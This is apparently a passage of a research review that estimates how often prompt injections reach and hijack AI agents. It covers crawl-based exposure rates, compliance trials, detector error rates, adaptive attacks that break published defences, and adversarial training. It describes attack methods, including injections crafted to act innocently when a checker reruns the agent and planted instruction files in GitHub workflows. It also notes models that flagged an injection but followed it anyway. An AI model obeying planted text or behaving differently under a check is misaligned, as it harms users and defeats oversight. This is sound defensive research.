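The same team tested whether language models would follow the injections it had found. It took 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them, giving each page in four formats. The researchers checked all 5,200 outputs by hand.

The format in which a model received a page mattered more than the model's size. When the researchers stripped a page down to plain text, models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs. The rate was 1.1% with the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and 0.2% with the server's raw response. Plain text removes the clues that a passage was hidden from human readers, so the injection looks like ordinary content. The smaller models followed the injection most often, in 8.0% of plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Closed-source models,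 such as OpenAI's, followed an injection in 5 of 800 runs across all formats.

Some runs counted as resistance only because the model failed to read the page. Raw responses and HTML are long and overflowed the memory of some models, so 25.8% of the raw-response runs and 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in errors. Leaving out the failed runs raises compliance only slightly, from 0.2% to about 0.3% for raw responses and from 1.1% to about 1.4% for HTML.

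In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for instance by warning about the page while returning the output that the injection specified.

These percentages are still not success rates in the field, because each distinct injection had the same chance of entering the sample, whereas an agent on the web meets common templates far more often than rare ones. The true average is lower if models have learned to ignore the most common templates, and higher if those templates work unusually well.

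### The arithmetic for a billion pages

At 8 pages per million, a billion randomly chosen pages would include about 8,000 with an injection. Compliance of 0.2% to 8% then gives roughly 16 to 650 influenced outputs, or between one per 62 million pages and one per 1.5 million. The result is proportional to exposure, so ten times the exposure gives ten times as many:

| Pages with an injection | Influenced outputs at 0.2% compliance | At 1.1% | At 8% |
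|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per million | 16 | 90 | 650 |
| 80 per million | 160 | 900 | 6,500 |

Most of these outputs would be harmless or merely annoying, such as a summary that breaks off into random numbers. If the aims on these 8,000 pages matched those in the combined dataset, about seven would try to extract data. Even at 8% compliance, about one page in two billion would succeed. Success here means only that the model's output followed the injected instructions, and the model in these trials had no mailbox or password to give away.

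An agent that reads 20 random pages per task would encounter about 1.6 injections per 10,000 tasks. Putting an in-house success rate into the formula would be a mistake. For example, the professional red-teamers' 31.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 would give about 2,500 hijackings per billion pages, but only by treating every page with a hidden joke or copyright notice as though a professional had written the attack.

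Agents don't choose pages at random, so they could meet injections much more or less often than an estimate from a crawl would indicate. People mostly send their agents to popular sites, where injections are rarer. But a crawl counts each page once, however many agents visit it. If an attacker got an injection onto one page that agents read a million times, that page alone would cause as many exposures as some 120 billion random page reads. The compromise rate could therefore jump within a day, even if the agents and the number of infected pages stayed the same.

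Some injections on a page also never reach the model. At least 45% of those in the crawl are in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with the page. An agent that gives its model only the page's text leaves these out, so its exposure rate is closer to 4 or 5 per million than 8.

### Is exposure rising?

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes another search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and had people review the results. Most of what remained was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search-engine promotion or attempts to keep AI agents away. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several sites with commands meant to delete the user's files.

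The malicious injections were crude. Some of the attempted thefts looked like experiments by website owners, and Google did not find significant numbers of attacks using the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. This finding agrees with the 13 extraction attempts in the other study, but the two studies are not independent because both searched the same archive for similar phrases.

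Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the underlying counts, so readers cannot calculate an exposure rate from the increase. If malicious injections kept growing by 32% every three months, they would triple in a year and increase tenfold in about two years. Three months is a short period on which to base a two-year projection, but a buyer of an agent should still consider the possibility of a tenfold rise in exposure.

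Both searches miss a good deal. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and contains little social media. It also has no email or private documents, where many of the attacks in developers' tests arrive. A website can hide an injection from the crawler by showing it only to visitors that look like AI agents. Searching for known phrases misses new or disguised wordings, and Khodayari and colleagues add that their search would miss injections in other languages and in images, so they call their count a lower bound. Their trials had models summarise pages rather than act on them, and an agent that can send email might be easier or harder to influence.

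### Alarms from security products

Security companies can observe some of the traffic that a web crawl misses. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of long malicious payloads (blocks of text sent to a model) rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of everything observed in May. If that were an exposure rate, it would be more than a thousand times the figure from the crawl.

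The 1% figure seems to apply only to long payloads, not to all prompts. Check Point Research's summary, dated 14 July 2026, describes it as a share of observed prompts, but the chart in the full report plots a median detection rate for long payloads, with a separate line for short ones that stayed roughly level. Check Point links the rise in the long-payload rate to indirect injection because long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive inside web pages and documents. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on the length of the text, not on where it came from.

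Detections can also be false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, shows that most alarms can be false when real attacks are rare. Its two specially trained detectors separated injections from harmless text almost perfectly by the usual measure. But with 999 harmless inputs for every injection, only 7% of one detector's alarms and 4% of the other's would be correct. If the first detector caught every injection, it would raise an alarm on about 1.4% of inputs, although only 0.1% were attacks. Check Point uses its own detector, which may be better or worse, but this example shows that an alarm rate near 1% could arise with very few attacks or even none.

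Detectors also miss attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors on attacks different from those they were built for. Two detectors made for production use missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that succeeded against a target model. The attacks they missed worked about as often as the ones they caught, so the detectors were no better at catching attacks that work than attacks that fail. If Check Point's alarms were all genuine but its detector missed attacks at this rate, the true share would be 2% to 3% instead of 1%. Since the detector could both raise false alarms and miss attacks, the May figure is compatible with anything from almost no attacks to attacks in about 3% of long payloads.

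The fivefold rise may be better evidence than the level, since a detector's errors partly cancel in comparisons over time, but only if the detector and the harmless traffic stay the same. Check Point reports that prompts came to include large blocks of web pages, documents and output from other tools as more organisations adopted agents. Some of the rise could therefore come from a change in what the detector was scanning.

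### Attempts, demonstrations and losses

Reports of prompt injections "in the wild" cover several kinds of event. In some, an attacker planted text, but nobody knows whether any agent followed it. In others, researchers successfully attacked a real product under controlled conditions. Only a few reports involve actual losses.

Malicious attempts do occur. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses", found in December 2025, with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 calls it the first reported case of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed ad checker. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another security company, Zscaler, found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents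 into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection by August.

The aim of a planted text is not always clear. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani lists ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. Two are attempts to move money, one of them $5,000 through PayPal, and one contains a command to delete files. Another contains a request for a secret API key, which Sewani classes as attempted theft. But it also contains an instruction to the AI not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking puzzles, so it may be part of a game. Sewani takes the reuse of wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. But according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither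 Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Some attempts reach AI systems through channels that the web searches did not cover. In May 2026 Check Point Research described phishing emails with invisible text meant to get them past AI-powered filters. Its annual report also recounts that Microsoft found 50 examples, from 31 companies, of instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking a link stored a note in the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. These are confirmed manipulations but not break-ins, since the companies were legitimate businesses trying to improve how AI systems recommended them.

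Dramatic demonstrations are easy to mistake for incidents. In Forcepoint's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a laboratory test of a single unprotected email summariser that the company had set up for the purpose. The test shows that the method can work, but no criminal had attacked anyone.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list, with 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Most are demonstrations by researchers, often against widely used products. In one, an email could draw data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. In another, a calendar invitation led Google Assistant to operate devices in the user's home.

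Brodt and colleagues identify the first real financial loss as the Freysa case of November 2024, in which someone persuaded an AI agent to hand over $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. Even this is a poor example of the danger to ordinary users, because Freysa was a public game in which players competed to talk the agent into releasing the prize money, and the winner messaged the agent directly instead of using an indirect injection.

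Brodt and colleagues' list contains 3 cases from 2023, 12 from 2024 and 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Over the same period, companies released more agents and more researchers tried to break them. Either change would lengthen the list even if each agent had become safer, so the increase does not show that attacks became seven times as common. Calculating a compromise rate requires the number of tasks that agents carried out, because 36 successes would be alarming for many uses in a million tasks but negligible in a trillion. Calculating a field success rate requires the number of attacks that agents met, including those that failed. The list gives neither number.

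The lack of confirmed thefts from ordinary users is weak evidence of safety, because a user may never notice a successful injection and a company that discovers one may not publish it. The public record therefore gives no reliable upper or lower limit on the compromise rate.

A company that runs an agent could do much better, because it can count the tasks. It could draw a random sample, look for injections in everything the agent read, and check what the agent did next. The sample would have to be large. If each task involves reading 20 pages, and 8 in every million pages contain an injection, 10,000 tasks would include only one or two injections, far too few to estimate how often they succeed. The company could use a detector to find more, but it would also have to check a sample of the tasks the detector didn't flag, since the attacks a detector misses may be just as likely to succeed.

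## Attackers that adapt, and agents trained against them

Most of the injections that researchers have found on the public web follow a few dozen templates, regardless of which agent reads them. Many security tests similarly use a static attack set, a fixed list of attack texts that the tester runs against every system. An adaptive attacker changes its attacks to suit the defence it faces, using the agent's response to each text to write the next one.

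A developer has to settle on a defence before it releases an agent. Anyone with access can then study the agent and keep looking for a text that gets past the defence, which stays the same until the next update. In a static test, the attacks exist first and the developer can look at them while designing the defence, so a low success rate may mean only that the defence stops those particular attacks.

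An adaptive attacker can learn from observed outcomes alone. The attacker in *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for injection defences, does this without knowing which defence the agent runs or what the user will ask for. *AutoDojo* describes this as realistic because the attacker only has to be able to post content that an agent might read and have the money to rent a frontier language model.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

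In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences, each with a method chosen to suit it. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

All the attacks follow the same loop: propose some texts, score them by how the defended system responds, select the best, and use them to improve the next proposals. The team used four kinds of attack:

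- The team found gradient-based attacks unreliable and used them against only one defence.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model has five rounds to improve a text and sees a score after each. It goes through 32 such sessions for each test case, and training then adjusts its parameters.
- In the search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another grades the results from 1 to 10, while a program keeps a varied pool of the best texts. The attack can query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.
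- For the human attack, the team held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it dealt with their texts.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are defences that change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted content, for instance by putting special symbols around tool outputs, so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to keep the model on the user's task. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated agent tasks, the benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but the search attack's success rate exceeded 95% against both. One successful text presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could help the user, so repeating the user's request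 didn't protect against it.

MetaSecAlign is a language model that its developers trained on simulated injections. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Four other defences are detectors, which scan text for injections before the agent acts on it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search attack succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of them and in 71% against the fourth, PIGuard.

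MELON relies on attackers not knowing how it works. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call as caused by an injection. Without any knowledge of MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time against a Llama model with this defence, because some injections happened to take effect only in the first run. With full knowledge of MELON, the attack quickly produced injections that tell the agent to behave innocently when it is only summarising, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

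The remaining defences did no better. StruQ, which also relies on training against injections, failed in every case the team tried. Attackers could still make a system protected by Data Sentinel do their task instead of its own, with over 80% accuracy. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, both of which mainly target jailbreaks.

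The gap between static and adaptive results also depends on the model. The table gives success rates on AgentDojo for four models with no extra defence:

| Model | Fixed attacks | Search attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |

The static test puts the models in roughly the right order but is a poor measure of how vulnerable they are. MetaSecAlign 70B is the Llama model in the first row after training against injections. That training cut the static success rate by a factor of seven but barely changed the adaptive one. GPT-5 Mini resisted best. Static attacks had a 0% success rate against it with each of seven defences and with none, so the static test could not distinguish between these set-ups. The search attack's success rate across the same set-ups ranged from 47% with Spotlighting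 to 81%, and was 69% with Prompt Sandwiching.

Nasr and colleagues also compared the search attack with the human contestants on 29 scenarios that both had attempted, each combining a task with a particular model and defence. The search attack succeeded in 69% of the scenarios and the contestants collectively in 100%. This comparison favours the contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it and up to about 500 people worked on each one, while the search attack had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than it. But the collective figure is more relevant for a popular product, since many people will attack it and may be able to reuse an attack that one of them finds.

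The contestants broke every scenario, but in one task where GPT-5 Mini had Prompt Sandwiching as its defence, only 0.2% to 0.3% of their submissions succeeded.

These results don't show that 90% of attacks on real products would succeed. The team assumed attackers with a lot of computing power, and most of the defences were research proposals, although Google sells one of the detectors, Model Armor. The team mostly tested each defence alone, whereas a company can combine several and block accounts that keep probing. The team also left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks could not work against them.

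The search attack's large query budget is a weaker objection than it seems, because when the attack succeeded, it needed a median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. A static test may therefore predict fairly well how often the copied templates that make up most injections on the web today will succeed, but it is a poor predictor of success for attackers willing to try a hundred variations.

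### Gemini in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind had reported a similar problem with its own model five months earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes several automated attackers. One, called actor-critic, uses a language model to propose injections and revise them according to how likely the target is to carry out the harmful action. Another, beam search, starts with a plain injection, appends random pieces of text, and keeps those that make success more likely. A third, tree of attacks with pruning, develops several rewrites at once and drops the unpromising ones.

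Defences that did well against fixed attacks did much worse against attackers that could respond to them. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that replaying old attacks can be misleading, since an attacker who adapts would stop sending texts that no longer worked.

Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on injections from its automated attackers, a method called adversarial fine-tuning. The training made Gemini 2.5 more resistant than Gemini 2.0 but far from immune. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same attack algorithms for training and evaluation.

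Those models are now several generations old. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a new version of the same gap. Fewer than 1% of attacks replayed from Gray Swan's public contest succeed against recent Gemini models. The team wanted to know whether prompt injection had been solved or whether the attacks had become too weak to measure the models' vulnerability.

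Its new attacker consists of 16 copies of a language model, in eight teams of two. Each copy can try 20 texts on the target, for a total of 320 across all copies. The copies leave notes for each other and can look up the best texts found so far. Each team begins with a strategy from a collection the researchers built by attacking an older Gemini model.

In each of the test's 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal is a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent also record blood pressure readings. The researchers chose harmless goals because they wanted to measure whether a model would follow planted instructions at all, and a model fooled by an injection might still refuse to steal data. Success rates for data theft would probably be lower.

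Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest target, resisted attack in all 100 scenarios when any of three weaker Gemini models attacked it with 150 queries. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 with the full budget. Against the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon succeeded in 66 scenarios within 150 queries and in 90 with the full budget. The target agent and scenarios were the same in all the tests against Argon, so the success rates of 0%, 13% and 34% differed only because of the attacker and its query budget.

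Outsiders may not have an attacker this strong, because the researchers ran the Gemini models without safety classifiers. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded against Argon in about 3% of scenarios within 150 queries. But that rate could rise to 13% once open models attack as well as Argon does now, even if nobody changes the agent.

Kurakin and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from experience. Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies, again with 150 queries per scenario. It succeeded in 65 of 100 scenarios when it had to start afresh each time, and in 95 when it could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios. Real attackers remember what worked and can tell each other, so a test that resets the attacker after every scenario may substantially underestimate them.

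These results are all for models without outside safeguards. In a smaller test, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with the safeguards Google includes for its cloud customers turned on. They used GLM-5.3 as the attacker and AgentDojo's goals, which are openly malicious. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. In the harmless-goal test without safeguards, it had succeeded against the same model in about 89% of scenarios within 150 queries. The safeguards, the different goals and the lower query limit could each explain part of the difference.

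### When the tester also supplies the training

OpenAI trains its agents on the attacks that its automated attacker finds, so a fall in that attacker's success rate may mean only that the agents have learned to recognise the kinds of attack it tends to find.

A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a developer's attacker uses only one family of tricks, which makes up half of outsiders' attacks. At first, every kind of attack succeeds 20% of the time. After the agent is trained against the developer's attacker, the familiar tricks succeed 1% of the time and the others 15%. The developer measures a fall from 20% to 1%, but outsiders' overall success rate falls only to 8%.

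This problem has occurred in practice with injection detectors. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 of them on public benchmarks, with each set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, which had supplied 1,116 of its training examples, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard much. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside the kind of data that an agent's tools return, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that weren't. The best detector on both agent benchmarks had training data that did not overlap with any of the benchmarks, but it had trained on inputs like those that agents read. Training on one set of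 attacks can therefore help against others if the examples resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Liu tested only fixed attacks, so all these detection rates would probably be lower against an attacker that adapts.

### Testing with an unfamiliar attacker

A held-out attacker is one whose attacks the developer has not used to train or tune the system. If the in-house attacker's success rate falls but the held-out attacker's does not, the agent has mostly learned to resist the in-house attacker. A fall in both rates means the agent has learned defenses that also work against other attackers.

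*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained models against one automated attacker and tested them against three others. The training attacker, PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite injections in response to feedback. At each training step, PAIR ran 30 rounds of eight new injections against the current version of the model, which was then trained on the strongest of the 240.

The researchers also corrected what they saw as a mistake in MetaSecAlign's training. That method teaches the model to prefer the answer the user wanted, but it also keeps the model's behaviour close to that of the original model, which injections easily hijack. Chen and colleagues replaced this reference point with an ideal model that behaves as if the injection weren't there:

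P_ideal(answer | input with injection) = P_original(answer | same input without injection).

The ideal model is hypothetical, but the researchers can calculate its answers during training because they added the injections themselves and still have the clean inputs.

They trained a small Llama model in this way and then reused the attacks that PAIR had found to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. On AgentDojo, they tested the larger model with the search attack that Nasr and colleagues had used:

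| Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo | Fixed attacks | Search attack, up to 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training against injections | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| MetaSecAlign's method, with fixed attacks | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| New method, with PAIR's attacks | 0.0% | 8.8% |

MetaSecAlign's method cut successful fixed attacks by 92% but successful search attacks by only 3%. Training on PAIR's attacks worked against both, even though the training examples included neither the search attack nor any agent tasks.

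The other tests had similar results. In a set of simpler tasks without tools, the search attack succeeded 93.7% of the time against the Qwen model trained by MetaSecAlign's method and 13.3% against the new model. For a second search method, the rates were 90.1% and 12.5%. The third attacker, PISmith, uses reinforcement learning, and the researchers trained a new copy of it against each model. It succeeded 94.0% of the time against the model trained by the older method and 1.8% against the new one, although it had only 10 attempts per task, compared with 800 for the search methods.

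These results are good evidence that an agent trained against one attacker can resist others, but they don't show that it would resist every kind. Both search methods resemble PAIR, since in all three a language model rewrites earlier attempts in response to feedback. No people took part in the attacks. Some of the improvement also came from the new training objective. Stronger training attacks alone reduced success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with MetaSecAlign, and the new objective reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. A developer that trains on strong attacks but keeps the old objective would probably see a smaller benefit.

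*ToolHazard* (2026) reports a smaller gain. After a model was trained on three kinds of injection, the success rate of three other kinds fell from 37.19% to 26.92%. A model trained on all six kinds did about as well, so unfamiliarity with the test attacks was not the main reason the gain was small.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on material held out of its training, but the attacker was mostly the one it had trained against, GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of the tasks for coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between about half and 89% of the attacks in these tests. GPT-Red's success rate was below 4% when it attacked GPT-5.6 live in scenarios from the public contest, with many chances to revise each text.

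GPT-Red produced the attacks in all of those tests. The tests show that GPT-5.6 can cope with new situations and with stronger attacks from a familiar attacker, which is useful but doesn't answer the objection about circularity. OpenAI also replayed attacks that people had written for the 2025 contest and, with one grading error corrected, GPT-5.6 resisted them all. Those people were held-out attackers for this purpose, but their attacks were fixed texts aimed at older models. A stronger test would give new attackers access to the finished model and time to adapt to it.

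### Training the tester again

Developers can reply that their attacker keeps learning too, as GPT-Red does in self-play. In a smaller self-play experiment by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist its current approach, and the attacker then switched to a new one. Later versions of the attacker also did better against nearly every version of the defender, old and new, so the attacker was not just forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones.

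This reply has some merit, because a low success rate for an attacker that has stopped learning may mean only that its attacks are out of date. An attacker that has kept training against the agent and still rarely succeeds has at least searched for the remaining weaknesses.

But it matters whether the attacker or the agent trained last. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against its models up to GPT-5.5, and then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In the live test, GPT-Red could try texts on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but its large training run had been against earlier models. An attacker with the time and money for a new training run could have trained against GPT-5.6 itself, and might have done better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a test in which the attacker trained last. The researchers used reinforcement learning to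 train a separate attacker against each defended version of a model, and then measured how often that attacker succeeded.

Retraining also can't teach the agent to resist tricks that the attacker never tries. Reinforcement learning strengthens methods that already work at least occasionally, so the attacker may never discover one that needs several unlikely steps before it has any success. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against other OpenAI models, so it may also share some of their blind spots. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has missed.

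An independent attacker could find some of these gaps, but good ones are hard to obtain. Researchers often withhold their code and trained attackers because criminals could misuse them. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker that they could download and run, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's safeguards on. A developer that finds a strong independent attacker will also want to train on its attacks, but will then need a different one to test the next agent because the first is no longer held out.

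## Access: does knowing more make the in-house rate an upper limit?

A developer knows far more about its agent than any outsider does. To protect Atlas, OpenAI wants to use its access to its models' internals, its detailed understanding of its own defences, and its large supply of computing power. If an attacker with all three advantages succeeds only 1% of the time, a criminal with none of them should presumably succeed less often, which would make the published 1% an upper limit on the success rate in actual use. OpenAI claims only that the extra access improves its attacker's odds of staying ahead of outsiders.

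The argument for an upper limit needs three premises:

1. The in-house attacker has everything an outside attacker has, and more.
2. Extra access never lowers the success rate of the best possible attacker.
3. The in-house attacker comes close to the best result that its access allows.

Let V(A) be the highest success rate that any attacker could reach with access A, for a given agent and set of scenarios. Call the outsider's access O and the developer's access D. If D includes everything in O, and extra access never hurts the best attacker, then V(O) ≤ V(D). If the in-house attacker's measured rate *r* falls short of V(D) by at most ε, then

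outsider's rate ≤ V(O) ≤ V(D) ≤ *r* + ε.

The limit is therefore *r* + ε, not *r*. If the measured rate is 1%, the limit is 1.5% with a shortfall of half a point and 31% with a shortfall of 30 points. Nobody can measure ε directly, because that would require knowing the best possible attack.

### What outsiders have that a test may lack

Access differs in both directions:

| | In-house attacker | Outside attacker |
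|---|---|---|
| The agent's private reasoning | Often visible | Hidden |
| The user's request | Usually known | Usually a guess |
| The result of a failed attack | Visible at once | Rarely visible on a victim's account, partly visible on the attacker's own |
| Number of tries | As many as the budget allows | Many on a practice copy, few on a victim before a ban |
| Places to plant text | Those the test's rules permit | Anywhere the attacker can write |
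| Websites, accounts and third-party tools | Those in the test, often simulated | The live ones |
| Ordinary software bugs | Usually outside the rules | Usable |
| Time | Until the test ends | Until the next update, possibly months |

Restricting where an in-house attacker can place text may rule out attacks that work in practice. Wallace and colleagues do not let GPT-Red change an agent's file of standing instructions. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) showed how a stranger can supply that file to agents that automatically review changes outsiders propose to software projects on GitHub. The stranger includes an instruction file in the proposed change, the set-up software copies it into the agent's workspace, and the agent loads it as if the project's owners had written it. Both attacks of this kind succeeded against seven of the nine models tested, including four that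 had resisted every attack placed in the text describing the change. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds, so better models may remove this weakness. But an in-house attacker that followed GPT-Red's rules would never have found it, however much of the agent's reasoning it could read.

Outsiders can also use ordinary software bugs. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Anthropic's Chrome extension. The extension waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check whether the click was genuine. Another extension could forge a click and make the agent read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This attack does not depend on the model obeying planted text, so Anthropic's injection rate would be the same with or without the bug.

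One feature of a live product can account for most of the successful attacks on it. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a personal agent called OpenClaw on a real server, with working email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. It ran 169 attacks on each of five models, and between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model. All 15 attacks posted in group chats worked on every model, because the agent trusted instructions from unverified members of the chat. Those 15 made up most of the 18 attacks that succeeded on the most resistant model. A test without group chats would have given that model a rate of about 2% (3 of 154).

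### Simulated agents and live ones

Isbarov and colleagues also measured how well simulations predict live results. They ran the same 69 attack routes on real GitHub workflows and in the simulated benchmarks AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. On GitHub, 14 routes worked. AgentDojo correctly predicted four of these, missed the other ten, and wrongly predicted success for eight routes that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu showed no successes.

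In one missed attack, the agent followed the injected instructions and looked for a password-like token that GitHub's software stores in a settings file. The simulation had no such file, so the agent found nothing and the attack counted as a failure. The false successes were attacks that GitHub's own restrictions would have stopped, for instance by blocking the network connection the attacker needed.

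AgentDojo's overall success rate of 17% was close to the true 20% because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so the simulation would have looked accurate to anyone who compared only the totals. A developer who fixed everything the simulation found would still have left ten of the 14 working attacks in place.

These figures probably exaggerate the gap for a developer's own tests. Isbarov and colleagues deliberately included routes that depend on live conditions, and none of the three benchmarks was designed for GitHub workflows. A developer can test its agent in a simulator that closely copies the real product. GPT-Red, for example, practised on a close copy of Andon Labs' vending-machine agent before successfully attacking the live one. The simulator therefore had the features that this attack needed, though it may have lacked features that other attacks would use.

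Simulators that use a language model to predict each web page introduce further errors. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small web agent in such a simulator. Without any attack, the agent completed 79.33% of form-filling tasks in simulation and 44.44% in a real browser. Stricter grading in the browser explains part of the difference. The simulator also weakened or dropped injections that it treated as implausible, which would make attacks look less successful. It sometimes removed buttons that the user's task needed, which would make attacks look more successful. The researchers measured attacks only in the simulator, so the net effect is unknown.

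### What outsiders cannot see

By contrast, an outsider who emails a stranger's agent has very little information. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of personal agents, assumes that the attacker gets one delivery and never sees how the agent reacts. The attacker does not know which model runs the agent, what it has stored in memory, or what rules its user has added. A company can also detect repeated attempts and ban the sender.

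The same study allows the attacker to build a similar agent and practise on it. This is easier with a consumer product, since anyone can subscribe and attack their own account. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) gives its automated attacker roughly this level of access to production agents. The attacker can inspect the tools and read the agent's responses, but cannot see the model's internals, private instructions or safety logic. An outsider can make hundreds of attempts this way and send the victim only the finished text. Being unable to see the victim's account then hinders the attacker only to the extent that text that worked in practice fails against the victim's agent.

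How well attacks transfer to other models seems to depend on their style. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used a gradient-based method that surrounds the attacker's request with near-gibberish. They built attacks on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and tried those that worked on seven other models. Success was 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models but below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks in ordinary language may transfer better. *AgentVigil* (2025) reports success rates of 71% and 70% for its attacks on agents running o3-mini and GPT-4o. The rates were 65% and 59% on tasks not used to develop the attacks, and 67% on a Gemini model not used to develop them. Those models were much weaker than current ones, and the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

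Attacks also succeed less often when the attacker lacks details about the user. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), attacks that correctly named the user and the model succeeded about four percentage points more often than attacks that used no names, and attacks that guessed the names wrong succeeded slightly less often.

### Does more information make an attacker stronger?

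Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoER* that an attacker can always ignore extra feedback, so the best possible attacker with feedback does at least as well as the best possible one without it. They add that this doesn't guarantee that any particular trained attacker will gain from the feedback.

In tests by Hofer and colleagues, extra access did not help a gradient-based attacker. It could read all of Qwen3-4B's internals and succeeded in 24.1% of attempts, while a search attacker that could only send texts and read the replies succeeded in 45.2%. The search attacker also used GPT-5 to write its texts, so access was not the only difference. But when the researchers replaced the gradients with random choices and changed nothing else, the first attacker did at least as well, succeeding about 33% of the time on a subset of the tasks, compared with 25% using gradients.

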